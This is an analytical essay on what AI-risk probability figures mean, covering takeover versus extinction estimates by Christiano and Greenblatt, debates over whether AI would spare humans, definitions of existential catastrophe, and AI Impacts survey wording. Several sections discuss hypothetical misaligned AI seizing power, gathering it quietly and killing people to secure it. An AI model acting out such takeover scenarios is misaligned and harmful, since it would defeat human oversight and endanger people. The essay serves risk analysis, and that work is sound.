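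The 2.6% comes from multiplying the chances that five safeguards fail. He thought there was a 90% chance that people would build superintelligence, a 30% chance that current training methods would fail to align it, and a 30% chance that further research would then fail too. He gave roughly even odds that a smaller disaster would frighten governments into stopping AI development, and an 80% chance that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. With exactly even odds the product is 3.2%. To get 2.6%, the chance that nobody stops AI development has to be 40%:

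0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

A commenter objected that errors in these estimates are probably correlated, so the estimates shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. The reviewer had said that each probability assumed the other safeguards had failed, which makes the multiplication valid. But the estimates themselves still have to account for the correlation. If current methods fail to align a superintelligence, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that further research fails should be higher than it seemed beforehand.

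He also describes the 2.6% in two different ways, first as his probability of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and later as his probability of extinction from misalignment. The last step in the calculation covers only whether AI could kill everyone. It therefore excludes an AI system that could seize power but couldn't kill everyone, even though a takeover by that system would count as doom under the first description.

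The closest figure in Christiano's breakdown is his 22% for takeover, more than eight times as high. Most of that gap must be real disagreement, because both figures include takeovers with survivors. Unlike Christiano's breakdown, the review's split shows how much of the risk comes from misuse, but it combines death with disempowerment, so a reader can't tell how many people the reviewer expects to die.

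### Christiano's figures in 2026

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He repeated that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

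The 15% matches one of his 2023 figures by coincidence, since the earlier one had no deadline. His probability of a loss of control at any time must now be at least 15%, but this doesn't show that it has risen above the old 22%. His view of the timing has changed more clearly. Later in 2023 he gave highly advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. If a takeover required such AI and followed in 22% of cases, the risk by 2030 would have been about 3%.

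In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That description also fits his September estimate of 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, since 10% is 2.5 times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. His estimate may have risen, since Constantin reports that new mathematical results by AI systems had influenced his view, but the quote doesn't show that it more than doubled in two months, which is what the headline suggests.

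Earlier that month he had given a series of public lectures in Toronto, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces in full. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth as humans do today, with any individual powerless to stop them. Unlike his 2023 definition, this one doesn't mention whether the systems share human values. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and hoped the actual probability was much lower.

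The press coverage again changed what he had said. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, wrote that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had applied those odds to the fastest possible development, without a one-year deadline. Wilkins also quoted him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to people being unable to live normally within a year because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage, but the headline leaves out the collateral damage.

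Christiano hasn't published updates to his estimates of 20% for mass death and 46% for a ruined future. In the lecture, he called it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. In his September statement, he said "most people could die" if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence, but he gave no probability.

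## How many people would die in an AI takeover

Turning a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction takes one more estimate: the chance that everyone dies if AI takes over. Write T for an AI takeover and X for human extinction caused by AI. Then

P(X) = P(T) × P(X given T) + P(X without T).

Suppose Daniel and Elena both put the probability of an AI takeover at 30%, and both think AI can't cause extinction without one. Daniel gives extinction a 20% chance if AI takes over, and Elena gives it 95%. His probability of extinction from AI is 30% × 20% = 6%, and hers is 30% × 95% = 28.5%. They disagree only about how likely a takeover is to cause extinction, but someone who saw only these results might think Elena considers a takeover much more likely.

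Readers can just as easily mistake disagreement for agreement. Farid puts takeover at 6.3% and agrees with Elena about what follows, so his probability of extinction is also about 6%. That makes him seem to agree with Daniel, even though Daniel thinks a takeover is almost five times as likely as Farid does.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would carry a 25% chance of human extinction and would kill, on average, about 50% of the people alive at the time. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

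His definitions are stricter than most. He defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power when they egregiously defy their developers' intentions and no other human group controls them. Power they gain through deals with people doesn't count if they largely keep their side. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. Multiplying his 25% by a probability of takeover by 2100 therefore doesn't give a probability of extinction by 2100.

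Greenblatt distinguishes three ways an AI takeover could kill people. AI systems might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. They might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that they are effectively dead, perhaps because humans feature so heavily in the systems' training. Or they might kill people to gain or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could cause more deaths.

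| Route, given a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Deliberate killing as an aim in itself | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| Struggle for power, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to 15% + 4% + (85% × 5%), or about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so the expected share of people killed in a takeover is roughly 50%.

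An average death toll of 50% of humanity is compatible with a chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 50%. The chance would be zero if a takeover were certain to kill exactly half of humanity, and 50% if it were equally likely to kill everyone or nobody.

John Clark Levin thinks superintelligence will probably kill either almost everyone or almost no one. In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, he argued that people facing boiling oceans would fight back, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He loosely compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it leaves no survivors or only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures aren't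 conditional on a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

The airliner comparison is weak evidence, since an AI system, unlike a falling aircraft, could choose how many people to kill. His point about resistance is stronger, though it depends on people noticing the danger while they can still fight. If he is right, a forecaster's probabilities of mass death and near-extinction should be almost equal, and it would hardly matter whether a question's threshold was 10% or 90% of humanity.

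Greenblatt has changed his estimates over time. In an earlier discussion, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone if it kills that many, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to 20%, so extinction could be at most 20% likely. After publishing the 2025 essay, he wrote in the comments that industrial expansion had perhaps a 35% chance of killing most people, and that something "effectively like extinction" was about 25% likely. His total for extinction rises to about a third if this 25% covers industrial expansion alone, but is unchanged if it covers every route.

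Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for a starting point by collecting classes of events that an AI takeover or extinction might belong to. His estimate of the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than his estimate of the odds of extinction. He describes the exercise as rough, and it can't supply the missing conditional probability because an average degree of control isn't the probability of a takeover.

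### "Violent misaligned AI takeover"

Greenblatt has also proposed a question that avoids the gap between takeover and extinction. He understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance of misaligned AGI killing all humans by 2032 at about one in a million, and asked why. Achiam might expect no AGI by then, think that only later and much smarter systems could take over, think that misalignment would never become that serious, or find a takeover plausible but doubt that it would kill everyone.

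Greenblatt asked for the probability of a "violent misaligned AI takeover" if AGI arrives by 2032, where "violent" means that many people die or are harmed. He prefers this to asking about extinction because he thinks a successful takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone, but would have a high probability of killing billions and would end human control of the future.

A forecast of violent AI takeover needs a separate estimate of the number of deaths, because "violent" could describe a takeover that killed a thousand people or one that killed seven billion.

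### Why AI systems might spare people

Greenblatt agrees with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that AI systems with total power and no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing them all. They disagree about whether the systems would have such a reason.

Greenblatt thinks even a very weak reason could be enough for AI systems to spare people, because doing so would take so few of their resources. They could expand until they had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while they moved everyone inside. He expects this to delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AI systems that plan to settle other galaxies would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach because of the delay. This would save people but not the Earth, though he thinks preserving the planet too would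 probably still use less than a billionth of those resources.

Christiano made a similar argument earlier, in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated that AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of total resources by killing humans. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would pay far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

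AI systems might acquire such a reason in training. Christiano expects their preferences to be messy, and sees many ways they could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made them. He could imagine the chance that this happens being as low as 50%, but not 10%. Greenblatt points out that people often respect the wishes of beings they have no use for. He doubts that humans would kill aliens for their planet if leaving them alone meant giving up so little.

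AI systems might also spare humans because someone else would reward them for it. For example, they could meet aliens who value human survival and would trade for it. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. In Christiano's example, humans or their successors keep control somewhere else in the universe and simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity. They then reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI system that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

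In the essay, Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that this motive isn't enough, because the systems are impatient, compete in an industrial race or never act on it. This leaves a chance of 85% × 80%, or about 70%, that the motive is enough. He raises this to about 75% to allow for AI systems that care a great deal about people or don't want to expand quickly. The remaining 25% is his chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

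Much of this depends on trade. In the comments, he put the chance that AI systems would care enough to spare people without trade at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them the incentive at about 75%, if they care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. A reader who accepts his other views but dismisses trade would expect most takeovers to end in mass death.

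### The replies from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), which disputes the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. He imagines them surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks, though it is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

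Humans also couldn't count on being able to buy the sunlight. Comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's labour is worth more than the land or sunlight it needs to live. Horses could still work when cars became able to replace them, but people sent them to glue factories anyway.

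Both sides think that sparing humanity would take less than a billionth of the resources AI systems could have. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the explicit premise that AI systems don't care about humans at all. He adds that if they did care, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because a human body runs on about 100 watts and everyone alive needs only about 800 gigawatts. The analogy therefore refutes people who expect indifferent AI systems to leave us alone because space is big, but not Greenblatt or Christiano, who expect AI systems to care somewhat or to get something in return for sparing us.

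Soares's essay makes many of the same points. It argues that an indifferent AI system would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, because it could have both. Soares responds to the idea that AI systems might care slightly about people by arguing that producing even slight caring is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He thinks developers who managed that could probably have managed the rest, so AI systems that take over are unlikely to care even slightly. This assumes that training makes AI systems care about people only if developers are skilled enough to aim for it, whereas Greenblatt's case requires training to produce a little caring by accident.

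When Christiano pressed him, Soares conceded that AI systems might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects them to replace us with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us. People who want to save nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Soares also said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo.

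Other critics question what "slight caring" means. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and points out that he would spend his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples. AI systems might likewise prefer a universe with humans in it, all else being equal, and still choose one more galaxy over saving them. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. People often behave this way, but it is unclear whether AI systems would.

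Trade has a similar weakness. Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that it is a mistake to expect AI systems to be friendly just because they reason well about cooperation. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay adds that buyers may not want what humans want, and that some might pay for a frozen copy of humanity or a pleasant zoo arranged to suit the buyer. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for us as death.

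### Deaths before AI systems are secure

Even if sparing humans would take few resources, that matters less while they can still fight back. Greenblatt thinks a tiny motive to spare people would prevent few deaths during the struggle for power, because killing them might raise the AI's chance of winning. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them.

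One commenter argued that AI systems only slightly smarter than humanity would find a killer virus the simplest way to prevent missile strikes, sabotage or a rival AI. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that AI systems might do better by gathering power quietly. He also noted that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Others replied that coup leaders need people to rule over and countries to trade with, while AI systems might need neither. This objection weakens the comparison with coups but not the argument for gathering power quietly.

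The death toll also depends on how powerful the AI systems are. Christiano thinks very powerful ones could make humans harmless using less than a trillionth of their resources, whereas weak ones might have to kill or threaten people to take over. He considers war between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because expanding a few days sooner could decide which of them wins, even though it gains them almost nothing as a group.

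### When the difference matters

Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, in line with his 2023 estimates of 11% for mass death from a takeover and 22% for takeover itself. He said the exact figure had little effect on how much he cared about AI risk. He would find 10%, 50% or 90% unacceptable, and he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover could prevent even if everyone survived. Greenblatt likewise thinks that moving the chance of extinction given takeover from 10% to 90% shouldn't change most people's actions much.

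This holds for someone who already regards losing control as a disaster and is choosing among ways to prevent it. The difference can be decisive for someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction and has other ways to do so. Suppose Daniel and Elena can fund either a safety programme that cuts the chance of takeover from 30% to 20%, or a pandemic programme that cuts the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points. Daniel estimates that the safety programme cuts the chance of extinction by only 2 points, so he should fund the pandemic programme. Elena estimates 9.5 points, so she should fund the safety programme. If both considered a takeover as bad as extinction, they would both count the full 10-point reduction and choose the safety programme. Whether a takeover with survivors is as bad as extinction is a separate dispute about values.

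The number of deaths also affects the value of measures that can't stop a takeover. Greenblatt notes that some of these could still save lives during the struggle. Better defences against engineered pandemics might be one example, but they would be worth little if AI systems were sure to kill the survivors later.

The expected death toll affects what people can honestly tell the public. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is almost certain would be misleading unless the speaker believed it. Soares replied that, on humanity's current course, every future he found plausible involved something he would squarely call death.

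Soares gave a similar answer in October 2025, when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all. He said yes, if people built it soon with anything like modern methods. His answer assumes that people build such AI, but not that it takes over, so it combines two claims: that the AI would take over and that everyone would die as a result. A listener who doubts the answer can't tell from it alone which claim to question.

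## Futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime LessWrong contributor, uses an example to show how far "doom" and "existential catastrophe" can differ in meaning. In it, AI systems take over but spare everyone, leaving humanity the Solar System and keeping the rest of the reachable universe, about four billion galaxies, for themselves. Many people wouldn't call this doom, and one of his readers thought it sounded like a good outcome. Nesov considers it a clear case of existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity would permanently lose everything beyond a single star.

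Nesov concludes that people who put p(doom) at 10–20% may also put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 90–98%. Someone whose figures are 20% and 95%, and who counts every doom future as an existential catastrophe, gives 20% to doom, 75% to futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential, and 5% to futures in which it keeps that potential. Anyone who hears only the 20% figure will probably assume that the other 80% goes well.

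This shows that the two figures are consistent, but not that many optimists hold both. Nesov, for one, gives extinction 20–40% and considers the loss of most cosmic resources very likely, because AI systems would give up little by sparing humanity but a great deal by handing over the galaxies.

A high p(doom) can also mislead. Someone who counts moderate disempowerment as doom could report a p(doom) near 100% while giving extinction only a 50% chance. Nesov suggests stating the probabilities of extinction and existential catastrophe together, because the difference between them is the probability that humanity survives but loses most of its potential. A single figure is enough only at the extremes, such as 98% for extinction or 2% for existential catastrophe.

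The comparison is valid only if both figures cover the same causes. One commenter pointed out that p(doom) usually concerns AI, while an existential catastrophe can have any cause. Someone who used the two terms for equally bad outcomes could still put p(doom) at 20% and existential catastrophe at 90%, if they thought other dangers added 70 percentage points.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

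Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called existential risks global and "terminal". His use of "terminal" includes outcomes other than death, such as a life sentence in prison for one person or permanent enslavement for a people.

Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. Three of them involve "posthumanity", his term for a stage at which technology has taken people far beyond present human limits.

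| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence turns the Solar System into a giant calculator to solve a maths problem; someone releases an engineered virus |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation collapses and lacks the resources to rebuild; a world government halts technological progress for good |
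| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only within an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A superintelligence with faulty goals takes over; one uploaded human mind outgrows all others and imposes its preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what we value, or achieves only a minuscule part of it | Evolutionary competition erodes our core values; aliens slowly conquer us |

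Badly designed superintelligence can cause either extinction (a "bang") or survival in a poor future (a "shriek"), so a single probability of existential catastrophe from AI can combine both outcomes. Nesov's example is a shriek if the people in the Solar System become posthuman, and a crunch if the AI systems prevent them from doing so.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He didn't divide this probability among the classes of disaster, though he considered crunches much less likely than bangs and gave shrieks a "substantial" probability. The 25% therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance of extinction.

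Bostrom also admitted that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a desirable future must include as many of the people alive today as possible, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek, because without advances in life extension almost all of those people would have died. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he added the word "desirable" to his definition of existential risk.

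### Four ways to define the loss

Greaves compares definitions based on extinction, on the value actually lost, on the expected value lost and on lost potential. One of her test cases is a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The same test works for Nesov's example. Suppose AI systems confine humanity to the Solar System, but people have a 1% chance of winning back the galaxies. Suppose also that the full future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, the Solar System alone is worth so little that it rounds to 0, and the expected value of the future before the takeover was 50.

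| What an existential catastrophe must involve | Does the takeover count? |
|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No, because people survive |
| Loss of a large fraction of the future's actual value | With 99% probability, but nobody can be sure while escape is possible |
| Loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value | Yes, immediately: expected value falls from 50 to 1, a loss of 98% |
| A large fall in the value of the best future still possible | No, because the best future is still possible |

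Greaves rejects defining potential as the best future still possible, because a dictatorship that looks permanent should count as a catastrophe even if there is a slim chance of escape. Defining existential catastrophe by the value actually lost is reasonable, but it has some odd implications. If helping someone across the road led, through an unpredictable chain of events, to a totalitarian takeover a century later, helping them would count as an existential catastrophe. She prefers a definition based on the loss of expected value, provided the loss is permanent, and argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to the same thing.

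Her preferred definition measures loss against what people already expect, so an outcome that seems almost certain counts as only a small loss. This matters for figures as high as Nesov's. Suppose the survivors' future is worth 5 rather than roughly 0, and the only alternative is worth 100. Someone who gives each future a 50% chance starts from an expected value of 52.5, and the bad outcome destroys about 90.5% of it. Someone who gives the bad outcome a 98% chance starts from 6.9 and loses only about 28%. If the cut-off is a 90% loss, the first person should call the outcome an existential catastrophe and the second shouldn't, although they agree about how bad it is.

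Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Greaves makes the general point that if a bad outcome is already close to certain, escaping it would be a eucatastrophe, but its arrival might not be a catastrophe. Nesov's 90–98% avoids this problem because he compares the outcome with what humanity could have achieved.

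### Where to put the cut-off

Even people who measure the loss in the same way have to decide how much loss counts as doom. Grace is an invented forecaster who thinks the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies humanity gets, and that AI systems would do nothing of value with the rest.

| Grace's possible futures | Value lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | 100% | 10% |
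| Humanity keeps only the Solar System | Almost 100% | 30% |
| Humanity gets 400,000 of the 4 billion galaxies | 99.99% | 20% |
| Humanity gets 400 million galaxies | 90% | 25% |
| Humanity gets nearly all of them | 5% | 15% |

Her probability of existential catastrophe depends on the cut-off:

- **More than 50% of value lost:** 10% + 30% + 20% + 25% = 85%
- **More than 99% lost:** 10% + 30% + 20% = 60%
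- **More than 99.999% lost:** 10% + 30% = 40%

Her probability of extinction is 10% throughout. The difference between 85% and 40% comes entirely from how she classifies futures in which humanity has hundreds of thousands of galaxies or more.

A commenter on Nesov's argument would call a future a catastrophe only if humanity lost roughly 99.999% of its potential, a far stricter threshold than Greaves's 50% or 90%. He doesn't want the term to cover an extremely good future just because a better one was possible. He also suggests replacing the percentage with a fixed amount of value. One unit would be the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and a future worth 1,000 units or less would count as extremely poor. A hundred billion equally happy people would produce 100 units per generation, so they would reach that limit in ten generations.

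His two proposals give different results for Nesov's example. A thriving civilisation that lasted for thousands of years in the Solar System could easily exceed 1,000 units but would still miss more than 99.999% of the value that Grace sees in the galaxies.

### Whether losing the galaxies is a loss

Several of Nesov's readers objected to the cosmic comparison. One found it absurd to group missing out on resources we don't have with the violent death of everyone alive. He wrote that most people start from their present lives and fear that things will get much worse. He also thought "existential" should mean a threat to existence, as it does when people call a war existential for a country. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but says the broader category would need a definition even under another name.

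Nesov answers that humanity does have a claim on the galaxies. It is the only intelligent species known to be nearby and could eventually reach them, so an AI takeover would remove that option. Another commenter doubted that humanity would use it even without advanced AI, since space debris might block launches or people might decide that other galaxies weren't worth the expense. It would be strange to call a flourishing civilisation doomed because it chose not to settle other galaxies.

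That objection is a good reason not to call every small future a catastrophe. It doesn't fully answer Nesov, because AI systems that confine people take away the option to leave later, which people who choose to stay still have. How much losing that option matters depends on how valuable the galaxies would have been.

Theories of value disagree about how much of its potential a given future loses. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, with almost no suffering among animals or digital minds. To illustrate the range of views, they score this utopia on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. It gets 0.0001 on a view that places no limit on value, and 0.8 on views in which value approaches a ceiling. It therefore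 loses 99.99% of the possible value on the first view and 20% on the others. If the cut-off for a catastrophe is a loss of 50%, this utopia counts as one only on the first view.

Uncertainty about how many galaxies humanity could reach matters much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion, five times Nesov's number. If value is proportional to resources, the Solar System holds a negligible fraction of the potential value on either figure.

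Greaves notes that premature extinction may not be enormously bad on "person-affecting" approaches, which judge outcomes by how they go for particular people rather than by total wellbeing. Someone who holds such a view might still regard permanent global tyranny as a disaster, so they would need a definition that doesn't measure other outcomes against the badness of extinction.

### What the AI systems do with the rest

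Grace assumed that AI systems would create nothing of value. If they instead filled the galaxies with flourishing minds, humanity's confinement might not be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction might not be one if successors of equal worth replaced people. Greaves adds that the systems wouldn't have to be conscious themselves, as long as they created large numbers of beings with good lives.

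Suppose AI systems achieve a fraction f of the value that people would have achieved with the same galaxies. The share of value lost is then roughly 1 − f, because the Solar System hardly affects the total. If f is 60%, the loss is 40%, which is below every cut-off Grace tried. If f is 5%, the loss is 95%, which counts as a catastrophe at a cut-off of 50% but not at 99%. So two people can agree on who will control the galaxies but disagree about whether the outcome is a catastrophe.

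One commenter argued that f is probably high in Nesov's example, because AI systems that leave people the Solar System evidently don't have completely alien values and would probably do broadly good things elsewhere too. This inference is weak if, as Greenblatt suggests, the systems spare people because of a trade or a very slight preference, since such a small concession would then be little evidence of how they would use everything else. The same commenter guessed that most people who accept the outcome would call it doom if AI turned the other galaxies into paperclips.

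Another commenter thinks AI systems would probably be better stewards of the universe than people, and so worries about doom but not about existential catastrophe in Nesov's sense. Nesov replies that humans have no less potential than AI if they get the time to develop. The first AI systems might also lose out, because if they failed to align their more powerful successors, those successors could push both them and humanity aside.

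In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes a similar split between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who hope for a "worthy successor" with very different values. Both groups want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should follow.

### Survival and the best feasible future

Forethought's "Better Futures" essays go further than Nesov. Even if humanity avoids both extinction and permanent disempowerment, they argue, it may achieve only a small part of what it could have. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

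expected value = S × F,

where S is the probability of "Surviving", meaning that humanity avoids near-worthless futures this century, and F is "Flourishing", the average value of the futures in which it does. He measures F as a fraction of the best feasible future.

For illustration, he sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which he describes as close to his own views. Ensuring survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk to survival. With S at 95% and F at 5%, the ratio rises to 361.

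MacAskill's illustrative figures also show the gap that Nesov describes. If the surviving futures average 10% of the best possible value and none is worse than extinction, at most a fifth of them can reach 50%, since a larger share would raise the average. So at least four-fifths of their 80% probability, or 64%, goes to futures that lose more than half the possible value. Adding the 20% for near-worthless futures gives at least 84%. Someone with these views could report a 20% risk of catastrophe or at least an 84% risk of losing most of the future's value.

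*No Easy Eutopia* argues that F is low unless people deliberately aim for a near-best future. A society might be rich, peaceful and free but mistreat its digital minds, choose the wrong population size or divide up outer space badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill model value as the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a future that does terribly on one factor is worth very little even if it does well on the rest. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5 but the product averages about 0.03.

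The model assumes that success in one area can't compensate for failure in another, which a sceptic would dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also examine which theories of value would make a wide range of futures nearly as good as the best. If value is proportional to resources, humanity can only come close to the best future by using nearly all the galaxies in close to the best way. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe changes little, because humanity's contribution is probably so small that it remains roughly proportional to resources. If the ceiling applies to humanity's contribution instead, and good and bad things count separately, one star system's worth of misery could remove half the possible value.

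A mostly great future is much easier to reach if the ceiling applies to the total after subtracting bad from good, but they find this view implausible. It implies that a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies good enough to offset them and one common-sense utopia could add up to a mostly great future. They acknowledge that the unlimited view also has a strange implication, since it favours a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader who finds this harder to accept than the result about galaxies has a reason to think that F is higher.

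MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against giving priority to better futures. On his figures, a project that cuts the risk to survival by 2 percentage points adds 0.2% of the best feasible value. A project to improve surviving futures would match it by raising F from 10% to 10.25%, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a policy adopted today will raise the average value of the far future by that much. The factor of 36 measures how much there is to gain without accounting for how hard it is to achieve. For this reason, MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

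Critics also noticed that the essays leave out futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had done so to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were very unlikely or unimportant. If they are included, the same average could come from a different mix of futures. For example, a 55% chance of the best future and a 45% chance of one equally far below extinction also average 10%, but then the most urgent task would be to prevent the terrible futures. The minimum of 84% would also no longer follow.

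Another participant in the thread compared society to a ship that should keep moving towards better waters rather than search for one small island it will probably miss. Moorhouse agreed that a gamble on the best future could be wrong even if it had the highest expected value. He hopes aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will lead to similar policies, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. He also warned against treating a future worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren, since it could still be far better than the world today.

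## The AI Impacts surveys: how the wording of the question matters

People who volunteer a p(doom) choose what it covers, whereas survey respondents answer a question someone else wrote, so their answers should at least refer to the same event. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, to future AI advances causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment of humanity. These figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. In 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5%.

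This question combines two outcomes, so a researcher who answered 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

AI Impacts asked about this combined event in three ways. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered in the fourth survey, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Portfolio reports that 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These pooled figures can't show whether the wording made a difference, but the 2023 results are available for each version. In those results, researchers oddly gave a higher probability to a narrower event.

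### The October 2023 survey

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In all, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

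With a response rate that low, the results could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering everyone $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people left after seeing the questions, since 95% of those who answered any reached the end. As a more direct check, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

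This is good evidence that committed AI safety researchers didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very high answers can raise. Senior researchers were also less likely to respond, with authors who had more than 1,000 citations responding at 69% of the overall rate, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Those who did respond were about as worried as everyone else.

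Each respondent received one of the three versions of the extinction question at random. About half got the general version and a quarter got each of the others. All three used the same phrase about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
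| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

If people used an AI-designed virus to cause human extinction, that would count under the first version but not, on a natural reading, under the second. Every case of the second event is also a case of the first, so the first should be at least as probable, but the researchers gave the second a higher probability.

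### Why the narrower event drew higher answers

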